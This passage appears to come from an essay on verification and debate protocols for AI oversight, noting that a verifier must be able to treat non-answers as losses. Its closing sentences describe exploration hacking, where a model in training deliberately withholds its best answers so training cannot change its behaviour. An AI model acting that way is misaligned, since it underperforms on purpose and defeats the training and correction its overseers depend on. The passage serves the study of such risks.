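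Finally, the verifier needs the power to treat a failure to answer as a loss. In the graph protocol, a prover who doesn't answer loses. NIST, by contrast, published Dual EC without getting a full explanation of its constant. A regulator can withhold permission to deploy a model until the company supplies the evidence. That works less well if the prover is the model itself. In exploration hacking, a model in training avoids giving its best answers so that the training process cannot reinforce them. The model loses those rounds of the debate but keeps the behaviour that the training would have changed.
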